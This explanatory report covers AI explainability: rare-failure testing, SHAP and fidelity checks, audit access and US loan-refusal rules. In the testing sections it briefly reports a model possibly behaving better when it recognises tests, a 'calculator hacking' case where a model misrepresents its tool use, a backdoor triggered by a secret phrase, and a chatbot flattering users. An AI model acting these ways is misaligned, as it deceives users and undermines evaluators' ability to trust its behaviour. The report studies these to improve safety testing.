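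Beaudouin and colleagues think that explanation generally brings more benefit as the potential harm rises, which justifies giving up more for it. This holds for storage and staff time, which cost much the same whether the system recommends films or detects tumours, but not for lost accuracy. If a readable model makes one more mistake in every hundred cases, the loss is trivial for films and grave for tumours. Higher stakes raise both the value of an explanation and the harm from any accuracy given up for it, so the stakes alone cannot determine whether a rule should require more explanation.

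### Reasons owed to the person affected

Some people would require reasons even if giving them improved no outcome. They argue that an institution with power over someone owes that person an explanation they can respond to, because people are more than cases to be processed correctly on average. On this view, high accuracy does not remove the obligation. If a benefits system is right 98% of the time, 20 of every 1,000 claimants get a wrong decision, and without reasons none of them can show that theirs was wrong.

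European law partly reflects this view. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to significant automated decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a way to challenge the result. France goes further for government algorithms. In 2018 its constitutional court called for explanations "in detail and in an intelligible form", and the French Data Protection Act now includes those words. Beaudouin and colleagues think this requirement would bar the state from using the neural networks common in image recognition unless robust tools exist to explain them. Private companies have no such general duty. For example, a grocer does not have to explain why it stopped selling a brand of crisps.

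London's work suggests the objection that people also rationalise their decisions afterwards, so a human official's stated reasons may not be the real ones. But a stated reason is still useful to the claimant, because the institution has committed itself to it. If an office refuses one claim for a missing document, it can't easily approve an identical one. Beaudouin and colleagues count this loss of flexibility as a drawback for the decision-maker, but it is much of the benefit for the claimant.

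The argument from dignity supports giving people the true reasons for a particular decision, but usually not a deeper explanation. Babic and colleagues describe an exception, in which a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model's predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one. Patients are competing under a common rule, and fairness may require that everyone can see the rule in advance. In this case, Babic and colleagues would accept a somewhat less accurate model if it were readable, although they would choose the more accurate one for diagnosing an irregular heartbeat.

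### How much testing a rare failure requires

London's case for validation assumes that a trial can measure the harm. A trial may be too small to measure the harm from a very rare, catastrophic failure. This limitation is the strongest safety argument for looking inside a model.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, which is very close to 3/*n* for large *n*. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

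| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A single failure raises the second figure from 30,000 to about 47,000. A study the size of the sepsis flag's, with 7,732 hospital encounters, could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 2,600 if the failure never occurred. That may be enough for one hospital, but not for a language model that receives a billion requests a day, where a failure rate of 1 in 10 million means 100 failures daily.

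The trials must also resemble real use, and many tests of language models do not. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. The detector labelled 98.9–100% of the traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. If a model behaves better when it can recognise a test, 30 million tests without a failure may reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere.

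Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more realistic method. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Most of the resulting forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in use. But the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real software closely enough. The method also relies on past conversations, so it can miss failures that appear only when people use a model in new ways or with new tools.

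The number of test conversations also remains a limit. Williams and colleagues warn that a one-in-10-million failure is unlikely to show up in a million simulated conversations; the chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. Statistical methods can extrapolate from limited tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. Such forecasts assume that the pattern in the tested queries continues in untested ones.

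### When internal evidence could fill the gap

A behavioural test usually records only whether the model failed. Its internal activity could also show how close it came to failing, much as an engineer learns more from measuring the strain in a beam than from seeing that the bridge is still standing.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested a version of this idea on very small language models. They chose outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to expect to see the output even once. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

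One group of methods searched for inputs that made the rare output likely, then corrected the estimate for having favoured those inputs. Another method recorded the numbers inside the network just before the output, split each record into two parts, and joined every first part to every second part. This could turn 65,000 records into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would have produced the rare output. This method is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

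The searches gave better estimates, though both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue the internal method, because some triggers are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can work back to the input. No search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but it is easy to calculate how often that code should appear. Testers would face a similar problem with a model trained to misbehave after a secret phrase.

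The experiment used models of one to four layers, fed them random strings, and defined a "failure" as a single word or word fragment. A catastrophe would more likely involve a long series of actions. The experiment shows that internal evidence can in principle reveal something about failures too rare to observe, but it doesn't give a usable failure rate for a frontier model.

Internal evidence could help most when researchers have identified the mechanism that a dangerous behaviour depends on. They could then check how active that mechanism is in ordinary use, even when the output looks harmless. They could also look for the internal activity a model uses to tell tests from real use, suppress it, and rerun the tests. If the behaviour stayed the same, the original results would deserve more confidence.

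Finding no sign of one mechanism inside a system does not rule out a failure that arises in a way nobody has thought of. Methods for examining a system's internals also need testing. A detector that catches all 300 known examples of deception could still miss up to 1% of similar cases, and examples that researchers create in a laboratory may differ from real ones.

### Four purposes of explanation

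Much of the disagreement comes from treating explanation as if it had one purpose. Rudin wants people able to find faults and combine a prediction with what they know, London wants patients to get accurate decisions, and the French rule gives citizens something to contest. A rule-maker can separate four purposes of explanation, and higher stakes affect each differently.

| Purpose | Depth that serves it | What higher stakes add |
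|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Decision reasons, or a readable model where people compete under one rule | Stricter checks that the reasons are true, and a reviewer with power to change the decision |
| Supervising a system | Behavioural evidence on when it goes wrong, sometimes with decision reasons | Trials with the people who will use it |
| Finding defects | A readable model if one is accurate enough, otherwise behavioural and internal evidence | A wider search by people independent of the provider |
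| Ruling out rare catastrophic behaviour | Behavioural evidence, with internal evidence where testing runs out | Deeper evidence, or limits on use if nobody can supply it |

When people need to contest a decision or supervise a system, higher stakes mainly call for better evidence of the same kind. A claimant who may lose a home needs more certainty that the stated reasons are true than someone contesting a parking fine, but has no more use for an account of the network's layers. A supervisor needs to know which outputs to doubt, and a longer explanation may only slow the work down.

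Even an imperfect explanation can be useful for finding defects, because a fault like the one in the pneumonia model can go undetected by every test that its developers thought to run. Babic and colleagues oppose requiring post-hoc explanations for approval but accept them as a source of ideas for researchers to test. Developers can check an explanation and discard it if it is misleading, which a patient or claimant usually can't do.

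Higher stakes call fairly directly for deeper explanation only when the concern is rare catastrophic behaviour. The reason is the number of trials needed to test for such behaviour, not the severity of the harm alone. A rule-maker can estimate that number by dividing three by the highest tolerable failure rate. If the provider can run that many realistic trials, behavioural evidence may be enough. If the estimate is 30 million trials and the provider can run only one million, even perfect test results cannot show on their own that the failure rate is tolerable.

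## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A claimant given a false explanation will contest the wrong thing, and a developer given one will look for the fault in the wrong place. Feature attributions are hard to check because they depend on choices that the recipient rarely sees, such as which other people the claimant is compared with. If a provider discloses those choices and gives a checker enough access to the model, the checker can test much of what an attribution implies.

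### How a Shapley value divides a score

SHAP, one of the two best-known attribution methods, applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A factor's Shapley value is how much the model's output changes when that factor is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the factors.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 500, and the lender wants to know how much the applicant's card balance and income each lowered it. The calculation needs a starting point, which SHAP takes from a reference group of other people. It replaces the applicant's balance and income with theirs and averages the resulting scores. Adding a factor then means restoring the applicant's own value. These are invented scores for two reference groups:

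| Applicant's own values in use | Reference group A | Reference group B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 | 620 |
| Card balance only | 560 | 590 |
| Income only | 580 | 560 |
| Both | 500 | 500 |

With group A, adding the balance first lowers the score by 40, and adding the income then lowers it by another 60. Adding the income first lowers the score by 20, and adding the balance then lowers it by another 80. The balance's average effect is (−40 − 80) / 2 = −60, and the income's is (−60 − 20) / 2 = −40. These averages add up to −100, the whole difference between 600 and 500.

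With group B, the same calculation gives −45 for the balance and −75 for the income, so the income is now the main reason for the low score, although the model and the applicant have not changed. Both answers are valid. Group A might be all recent applicants and group B only the approved ones, and the applicant may fall short of each for different reasons. A checker therefore cannot assess the statement "your card balance was the main reason" without knowing which group the lender used.

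For any number of factors *d*, the Shapley value of factor *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ v(S and *j*) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in that set, and v(S) is the score when only those factors have the applicant's own values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before *j*. An exact calculation takes 2ᵈ scores, more than a million for 20 factors, so software often estimates the values from a sample. Tree-based models are an exception because they have a faster exact method, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

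People easily mistake a Shapley value for the effect of changing one factor. The Shapley rule attributes 60 points of the applicant's lower score to the balance, but reducing the balance to the level of group A would raise the score by 80 points on average, from 500 to 580. The figures differ because the two factors lower the score by 40 and 20 points separately but by 100 together, and the Shapley rule splits the extra 40 points equally between them. The 80-point rise also assumes that only the balance changes. In real life, paying off a card might drain the applicant's savings, which the model may count too.

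When factors are correlated, there is also a choice between two versions of SHAP. The common version mixes the applicant's values with other people's as if the factors were independent, which can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The conditional version avoids this by averaging only over people who share the applicant's values added so far. However, it can assign part of the score to a factor the model never uses, because that factor correlates with one the model does use. Sarpong and Commey recommend the common version as the default for data in tables, and it also suits a rule about which factors a model actually used.

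### Randomising the model

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test methods that produce maps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. They replaced the network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. They then compared each new map with the original.

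Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps even after randomisation had erased everything the network had learned. The maps from two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should. The Integrated Gradients map of a bird photograph still looked like the bird after several rounds of randomisation, but its positive and negative pixels no longer matched those in the original map.

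The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it had for a network trained on the correct labels. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. A map that clearly outlines a tumour is therefore not evidence that the model used the tumour to reach its decision.

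Later work suggests that whether a method passes can depend on the model and task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a newer image model, built to be interpretable, changed greatly when its weights were randomised. A provider should therefore run the test on its own model and task instead of citing a published result for the method.

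Passing a randomisation test is also weak evidence, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead. Sarpong and Commey list no published randomisation results for SHAP or LIME, the methods that lenders are more likely to use. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

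### Disagreement between methods and models

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the factors in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and negative if they tend to be reversed.

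For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative correlations in multiple cases. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, SHAP and LIME had a correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

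Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. In a separate survey, 14 people described how they resolved them at work. Seven relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no answer, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

Two explanations can disagree without either being false. LIME describes how the model behaves close to one case, whereas SHAP compares the case with a reference group. Sarpong and Commey think it would be strange if methods that compute such different quantities agreed. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to correlated factors and to interactions like the one between balance and income, and proposes a way to find the regions of the data in which explanations agree. A lender could use this method to identify the applicants for whom it is safe to give a single list of reasons.

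The same method can also give different explanations for models that make identical predictions. For example, two models might both rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of earlier convictions and the other mainly because of age. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied SHAP to pairs of models that made identical predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Explanations differed most between tree-based models and linear ones, which cannot represent interactions.

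Both explanations could be true, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and two models that both predict "high risk" may still give different scores. The finding supports Rudin's warning about explaining a complex model with a simpler one that copies its decisions.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining why it refused a loan. The developer wants the most revealing explanation available, while the bank would prefer one that the applicant can't contest. The bank can choose the attribution method, its settings, the reference group, and which of several equally accurate models to use, without any of these choices looking wrong. On a German lending dataset with 20 factors, the researchers found more than 100 different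 counterfactual explanations for each applicant, all of them true, so the bank could send whichever suited it.

Providers can also make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) notes this and concludes that no post-hoc method can certify that a model treats groups fairly.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing refusal rates between groups. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but it does not help an applicant who has a legal right to accurate reasons, because someone then has to check the explanation itself.

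A rule can limit the provider's freedom by requiring it to fix the method, settings and reference group in advance and use them for every applicant. The provider could still pick a convenient reference group at the outset, so the regulator should specify or approve the group. Bordt and colleagues doubt that even an examiner with full access could show that one reasonable choice is more correct than another. But a checker can still establish whether a statement is true given the provider's declared choices.

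### Measuring fidelity

Sarpong and Commey review a dozen ways to evaluate attributions. Five of them are particularly useful to a checker.

| Test | What the checker does | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Replaces the top-ranked factors and measures how far the output moves | Model outputs | The altered cases may be unlike any real one |
| Infidelity | Compares the changes that the attribution predicts with the actual changes | Model outputs and a set of changes to try | The result depends on which changes the checker tries |
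| Remove and retrain | Deletes the top-ranked factors from the data, trains a new model and measures the lost accuracy | Training data and computing power | Expensive, and the new model is not the one in use |
| Randomisation | Scrambles the weights or labels and looks for a change in the explanation | Weights or training data | Passing proves little |
| Planted shortcut | Trains a model to rely on a known clue and sees whether the method finds it | Training data | The clue may not resemble a real fault |

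The loan example shows how infidelity works. With group A, the Shapley values predict that replacing the balance will raise the score by 60, replacing the income by 40 and replacing both by 100. The actual increases are 80, 60 and 100. The errors are 20, 20 and 0, so the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 16 points. A checker might accept an error of that size for a model whose scores range over several hundred points, but not if 10 points separate approval from refusal.

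Shapley values always add up exactly to the difference in scores, by construction, so a provider cannot cite this as evidence of fidelity. The planted shortcut is the only test in the table with a known right answer, but it evaluates the method on a specially trained model, not the particular explanation an applicant received. The measures also conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another, so a single favourable measure from a provider is weak evidence of fidelity.

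### A procedure for the checker

The following steps assume a lender that sends applicants reasons based on SHAP, but they work for most models that use tables of data.

1. **State the claim so that it could turn out to be false.** "Your card balance was the main reason" could become "replacing the balance with values from group A raises this applicant's score more than replacing any other factor". In the example this is true, because the balance is worth 80 points and the income 60. With group B it is false, because the balance is worth 60 and the income 90. The lender should supply its method, settings, reference group and model version along with the claim.

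2. **Change the factor and rerun the model.** The checker first confirms that the model reproduces the score on file, which guards against testing the wrong version. They then replace the factor with realistic values and leave the others alone. If the score hardly moves, they should also try the factor together with other important ones, since its effect may appear only in combination.

3. **Compare methods and reference groups.** Sarpong and Commey propose an order for investigating a disagreement. The checker makes sure that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same factors, then compares their reference groups and their treatment of correlated factors, and then increases the number of samples to rule out estimation error. Only a difference that survives all this counts as a real disagreement. If the main reason depends on a defensible choice of group, the lender should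 disclose that.

4. **Measure fidelity on held-out cases.** These are cases that the lender did not select or use to tune the explanation method. The checker should set the pass mark beforehand and report results separately for smaller groups, because Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations tend to be less accurate for demographic minorities. The 3/*n* rule for clean trials applies here too. If a random sample of 300 letters contains no false main reason, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all letters do.

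5. **Record the access.** The report should list what the checker could query, inspect and retrain, and what the lender withheld.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. Black-box access covers only the model's outputs. White-box access adds its weights, its internal activity and the ability to train it further. Many levels of access fall between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

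| Access | What a checker can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Recompute SHAP or LIME, replace factors, test counterfactuals, compare refusal rates | How the model behaves on inputs that nobody tried |
| Model weights | All of the above, plus gradient methods, weight randomisation, faster searches for failures and a study of internal activity | Whether a fault came from the training data |
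| Training and development records | Trace a fault to the data or labels, and see which settings the developer tried; with enough computing power, retrain on shuffled labels or without a factor | How the finished model behaves, unless the checker can also run it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the model, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but point out that no finite number of them can rule out a failure without further assumptions. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

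How much access a checker needs depends on the claim. Outputs are usually enough to check the reasons for one refused loan, because the checker can rerun that case as often as necessary, but they are not enough to check that a model never takes ethnicity into account. Casper and colleagues give the similar example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. A set of unbiased answers would be weak evidence that it doesn't. The evidence would be stronger if nobody could work out a user's politics from the model's internal activity, although the methods for reading such activity are imperfect.

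Auditors can get access in ways that help protect trade secrets, which providers often object to exposing. An auditor can run tests on the provider's own servers without receiving a copy of the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site. When they wrote, no one had solved the problem of designing a testing interface that is both flexible and secure, so a regulator that needs deep access soon may find the secure room more practical.

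### Explanation cards

A correct explanation can still lead its reader to a false conclusion. As a remedy, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes accompanying an explanation with a card that lists which conclusions the reader can and can't draw from it. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg worked on both explanation cards and the 2022 critique of post-hoc explanations.

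One example loan card uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. An applicant with no savings is refused a loan and advised to save 100 marks before applying again. From this advice alone, the applicant can't tell whether saving more would also work, or whether the advice will still hold after a change of job. According to the card, any larger amount also works, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the decision.

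The paper also proves that a counterfactual gives almost no information about a model if it holds only at a single point. To be informative, it must hold throughout some region around the suggested values or the applicant's own. The card gives the size of that region, so an applicant can see whether a trivial change in circumstances would invalidate the advice.

The paper's other card is for a doctor using SHAP to understand a prediction of heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient, and the values rise with age among similar patients. In one of the paper's examples, raising only the age lowers the predicted risk, though the doctor might infer from this trend that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. The SHAP values of other factors, such as chest pain during exercise, can change along with age and outweigh the trend.

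The card therefore shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients between two lines, which mark the largest and smallest changes in prediction from changing age alone. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not treat the trend as the effect of age. That interpretation is exactly right only for additive models, in which each factor's contribution does not depend on the others. People can often read such models directly, so they have less need for SHAP there.

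Günther and colleagues think that cards could help providers and deployers meet transparency duties under the EU AI Act, but they have not yet tested whether readers of the cards make fewer mistakes. Each card also has to suit a particular method and audience, and the one for SHAP is fairly technical. An adversarial setting adds another difficulty, because the provider writes the card and still chooses which explanation to put on it.

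Still, a card gives a checker more to test than a list of factors does. If a lender promises that its advice holds within a region, the checker can draw random cases from that region, run them through the model and count the exceptions. For the applicant with a score of 500, the lender could state on the card that the comparison is with group A, that income becomes the main reason if the comparison is with group B, and that reducing the credit card balance to group A's level would add 80 points on average if nothing else changed.

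## Explaining a refused loan

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons, whatever kind of model it used. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The duty still stands, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has withdrawn its guidance on applying it to AI. The Bureau has also removed from Regulation B the test that made lists of reasons most useful for finding discrimination. EU law instead gives applicants a right to information about how an automated decision works.

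### What the lender has to send

Under the definition of "adverse action" in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the duty to explain a refusal also applies when a lender closes an account, turns down a request for a higher limit, or worsens one customer's terms while leaving similar accounts alone. It applies to an offer of a smaller loan too, unless the applicant accepts it.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender that refuses a loan to send a written notice within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. An applicant who has to ask has 60 days to do so, and the lender then has 30 days to reply. Lenders that received 150 or fewer applications in the previous year may give their reasons orally. A business applicant with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in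 writing.

The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just cite its "internal standards or policies". The Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. However, the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car.

The lender does not have to explain in the letter how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant refused because of "age of automobile" may therefore not know whether the car was too old or too new.

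Many lenders combine a scoring model with fixed rules and a loan officer's judgment, and the reasons given for a refusal must come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses the loan, the letter must give the officer's reasons. If the score falls in a borderline band and the officer refuses after a review, the reasons must come from both stages. If a fixed rule, such as one about bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. An accurate analysis of the scoring model can therefore produce a letter that gives the wrong reasons, because a fixed rule or an officer may have caused the refusal.

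### Choosing reasons from a score

The official comments accept two methods of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with three factors and a pass mark of 140, and compares a refused applicant with people who only just passed.

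| Factor | Applicant's points | Group's average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Card balances | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Total | 90 | 142 | 52 |

Length of credit history is the main reason, followed by card balances. Time in the current job accounts for only 2 of the 52 missing points, so it is hard to call a principal reason, although Regulation B sets no minimum. The lender could comply by listing just the first two.

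The other accepted method can change the order of the reasons. If all applicants average 38 points for credit history, 50 for card balances and 41 for time in the job, the shortfalls are 18, 20 and 1, so card balances now come first. Regulation B does not require the lender to rank its reasons, so the same two-item letter would satisfy either method. A lender that gave only one reason could name a different factor depending on which group it used for comparison.

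Because a scorecard adds up points, these shortfalls are the same size as the Shapley values calculated against the same group. A model in which factors interact has no separate points for each factor, so a lender can't apply either accepted method directly. The comments allow any other method whose results are "substantially similar", but they don't explain how to judge similarity when there is nothing to compare the results with. A lender using SHAP on a neural network can argue that this follows the same idea, but an examiner would have trouble proving or disproving that the results are similar enough.

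The letter also leaves out how much each factor would have to change. If this applicant's credit history earned the group's average of 55 points, the total would rise only to 125, which is still a refusal. Raising the points for card balances to the group's average as well would bring the total to exactly 140. But a person can lengthen a credit history only by waiting. Card balances are the only factor the applicant can change quickly, and if the scorecard awards at most 60 points for them, paying off every card would bring the total only to 120.

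### The key factors behind a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing a loan to disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the person's credit. The statute, as the CFPB (2024) quotes it, requires the factors to be listed in order of their effect on the score.

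The key factors explain the credit score, while the reasons under Regulation B explain the lender's decision. Suppose a credit agency gives an applicant a score of 640, mainly because of high card balances and a late payment. The lender's own model uses that score, the applicant's income and the size of the loan, and refuses the application mainly because the loan is too large for the income. The card balances and late payment are true key factors, but they do not include the main reason for the refusal.

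The official comments therefore state that disclosing key factors does not satisfy the ECOA. The lender also cannot merely say that it consulted a credit report. If it refused the loan because of overdue debts on that report, it has to give those debts as the reason.

The two laws also cover different people and decisions. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* notes that the FCRA protects only consumers but applies to some job and insurance decisions as well as credit. The ECOA is limited to credit, including loans to businesses.

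An examiner may need access to two models to check both lists. The lender can supply its own model, but the credit agency usually controls the model that produces the score and sends the lender a list of the key factors. In that case, an examiner at the lender can confirm that the letter repeats the agency's list, but not that the list is accurate.

### AI models and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The duty to explain therefore limits which models a lender can use. A lender may legally refuse people with an opaque model only if it can find out why they were refused.

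In a second circular, issued in 2023, the CFPB warned that lenders using sample forms with common reasons for refusal could not tick the nearest reason if the real one was missing. For example, if an algorithm marked someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

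On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among them as well. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because the Bureau was still reviewing its guidance.

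The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own, and their main points rest on official comments that the Bureau did not withdraw with them. Those comments require lenders to give accurate reasons and forbid ticking the closest reason on the form when the actual reason isn't listed. They also give an example of how specific a reason should be: a lender that counts only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

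Lenders and examiners have lost an official explanation of how these principles apply to unusual data. The example of bank references suggests that "insufficient projected income" is not a fair description of a low score based on someone's profession, since in both cases the broader phrase hides what the lender counted, but a lender could now argue that it is fair. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025), but an examiner would do better to cite the comments.

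### Finding discrimination without the effects test

Reasons for refusal were also meant to help expose discrimination. For nearly 50 years, Regulation B supported this use with the "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under that test, a practice that disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing it met a legitimate business need, unless a method with less unequal effects could reasonably have met the same need.

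The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April 2026. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated that "the Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The duty to give reasons is unchanged. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), which is highly critical of the rule, lists adverse action notices among the provisions left untouched, and the amended regulation still contains the provisions on these notices.

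The Bureau's main argument is that the ECOA's text doesn't refer to the effects of an action, unlike other discrimination laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims. It also worried that lenders would consider race or sex when setting policies, to avoid unequal results. Opponents replied that the ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, a phrase the Supreme Court had used in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law. They also cited a 1976 Senate report according to which courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. Many argued that the disparate impact test matters most for AI models, where intent is hard to prove.

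In a hypothetical example of how the change affects the use of reasons, an examiner collects a lender's refusal letters and sorts them by main reason and by group.

| Main reason | Refusals per 1,000 applicants, group A | Refusals per 1,000 applicants, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 60 | 180 |
| All other reasons | 140 | 120 |
| Total | 200 | 300 |

Group B has 100 more refusals, and length of residence accounts for the whole gap. Under the effects test, the examiner would next have asked whether the lender needed this factor or could have predicted repayment about as well with one that produced a smaller gap. The practice could be unlawful even if every refusal letter was accurate.

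Under the amended rule, the examiner has to show that someone intended the disadvantage. The new official comment, which NCLC reproduces, prohibits neutral criteria only where they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". The letters identify the factor but not why the lender uses it, so the examiner needs emails, minutes or the model developers' records to show intent. If a machine-learning model picked up the pattern by itself, there may be no such intention. The outcome is less clear if the lender later notices the pattern and keeps the factor anyway.

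Stated reasons can still help reveal intentional discrimination. If a lender refuses one applicant for having lived too briefly at their address but approves an otherwise similar applicant who has lived at theirs for even less time, the stated reason may be a pretext. Making this comparison requires individual files, not just totals.

Even the totals are hard to produce. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race except for certain purposes, such as monitoring home loans, so examiners of other loans often have to estimate an applicant's group from details such as name and address. The Bureau has signalled that lenders may still make such estimates and monitor outcomes for their own purposes, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. But a separate rule of 1 May 2026 dropped reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business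 loans, so outsiders will not be able to use those data to build a table like the one above. In its online introduction to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Bureau describes this change as part of reducing compliance burdens.

Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing-related loans, and some states have their own rules for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) cautions lenders that they may still be liable under both. An examiner should therefore check which law applies before discarding evidence of unequal effects, since the same evidence could support a claim over a mortgage but not one over a car loan.

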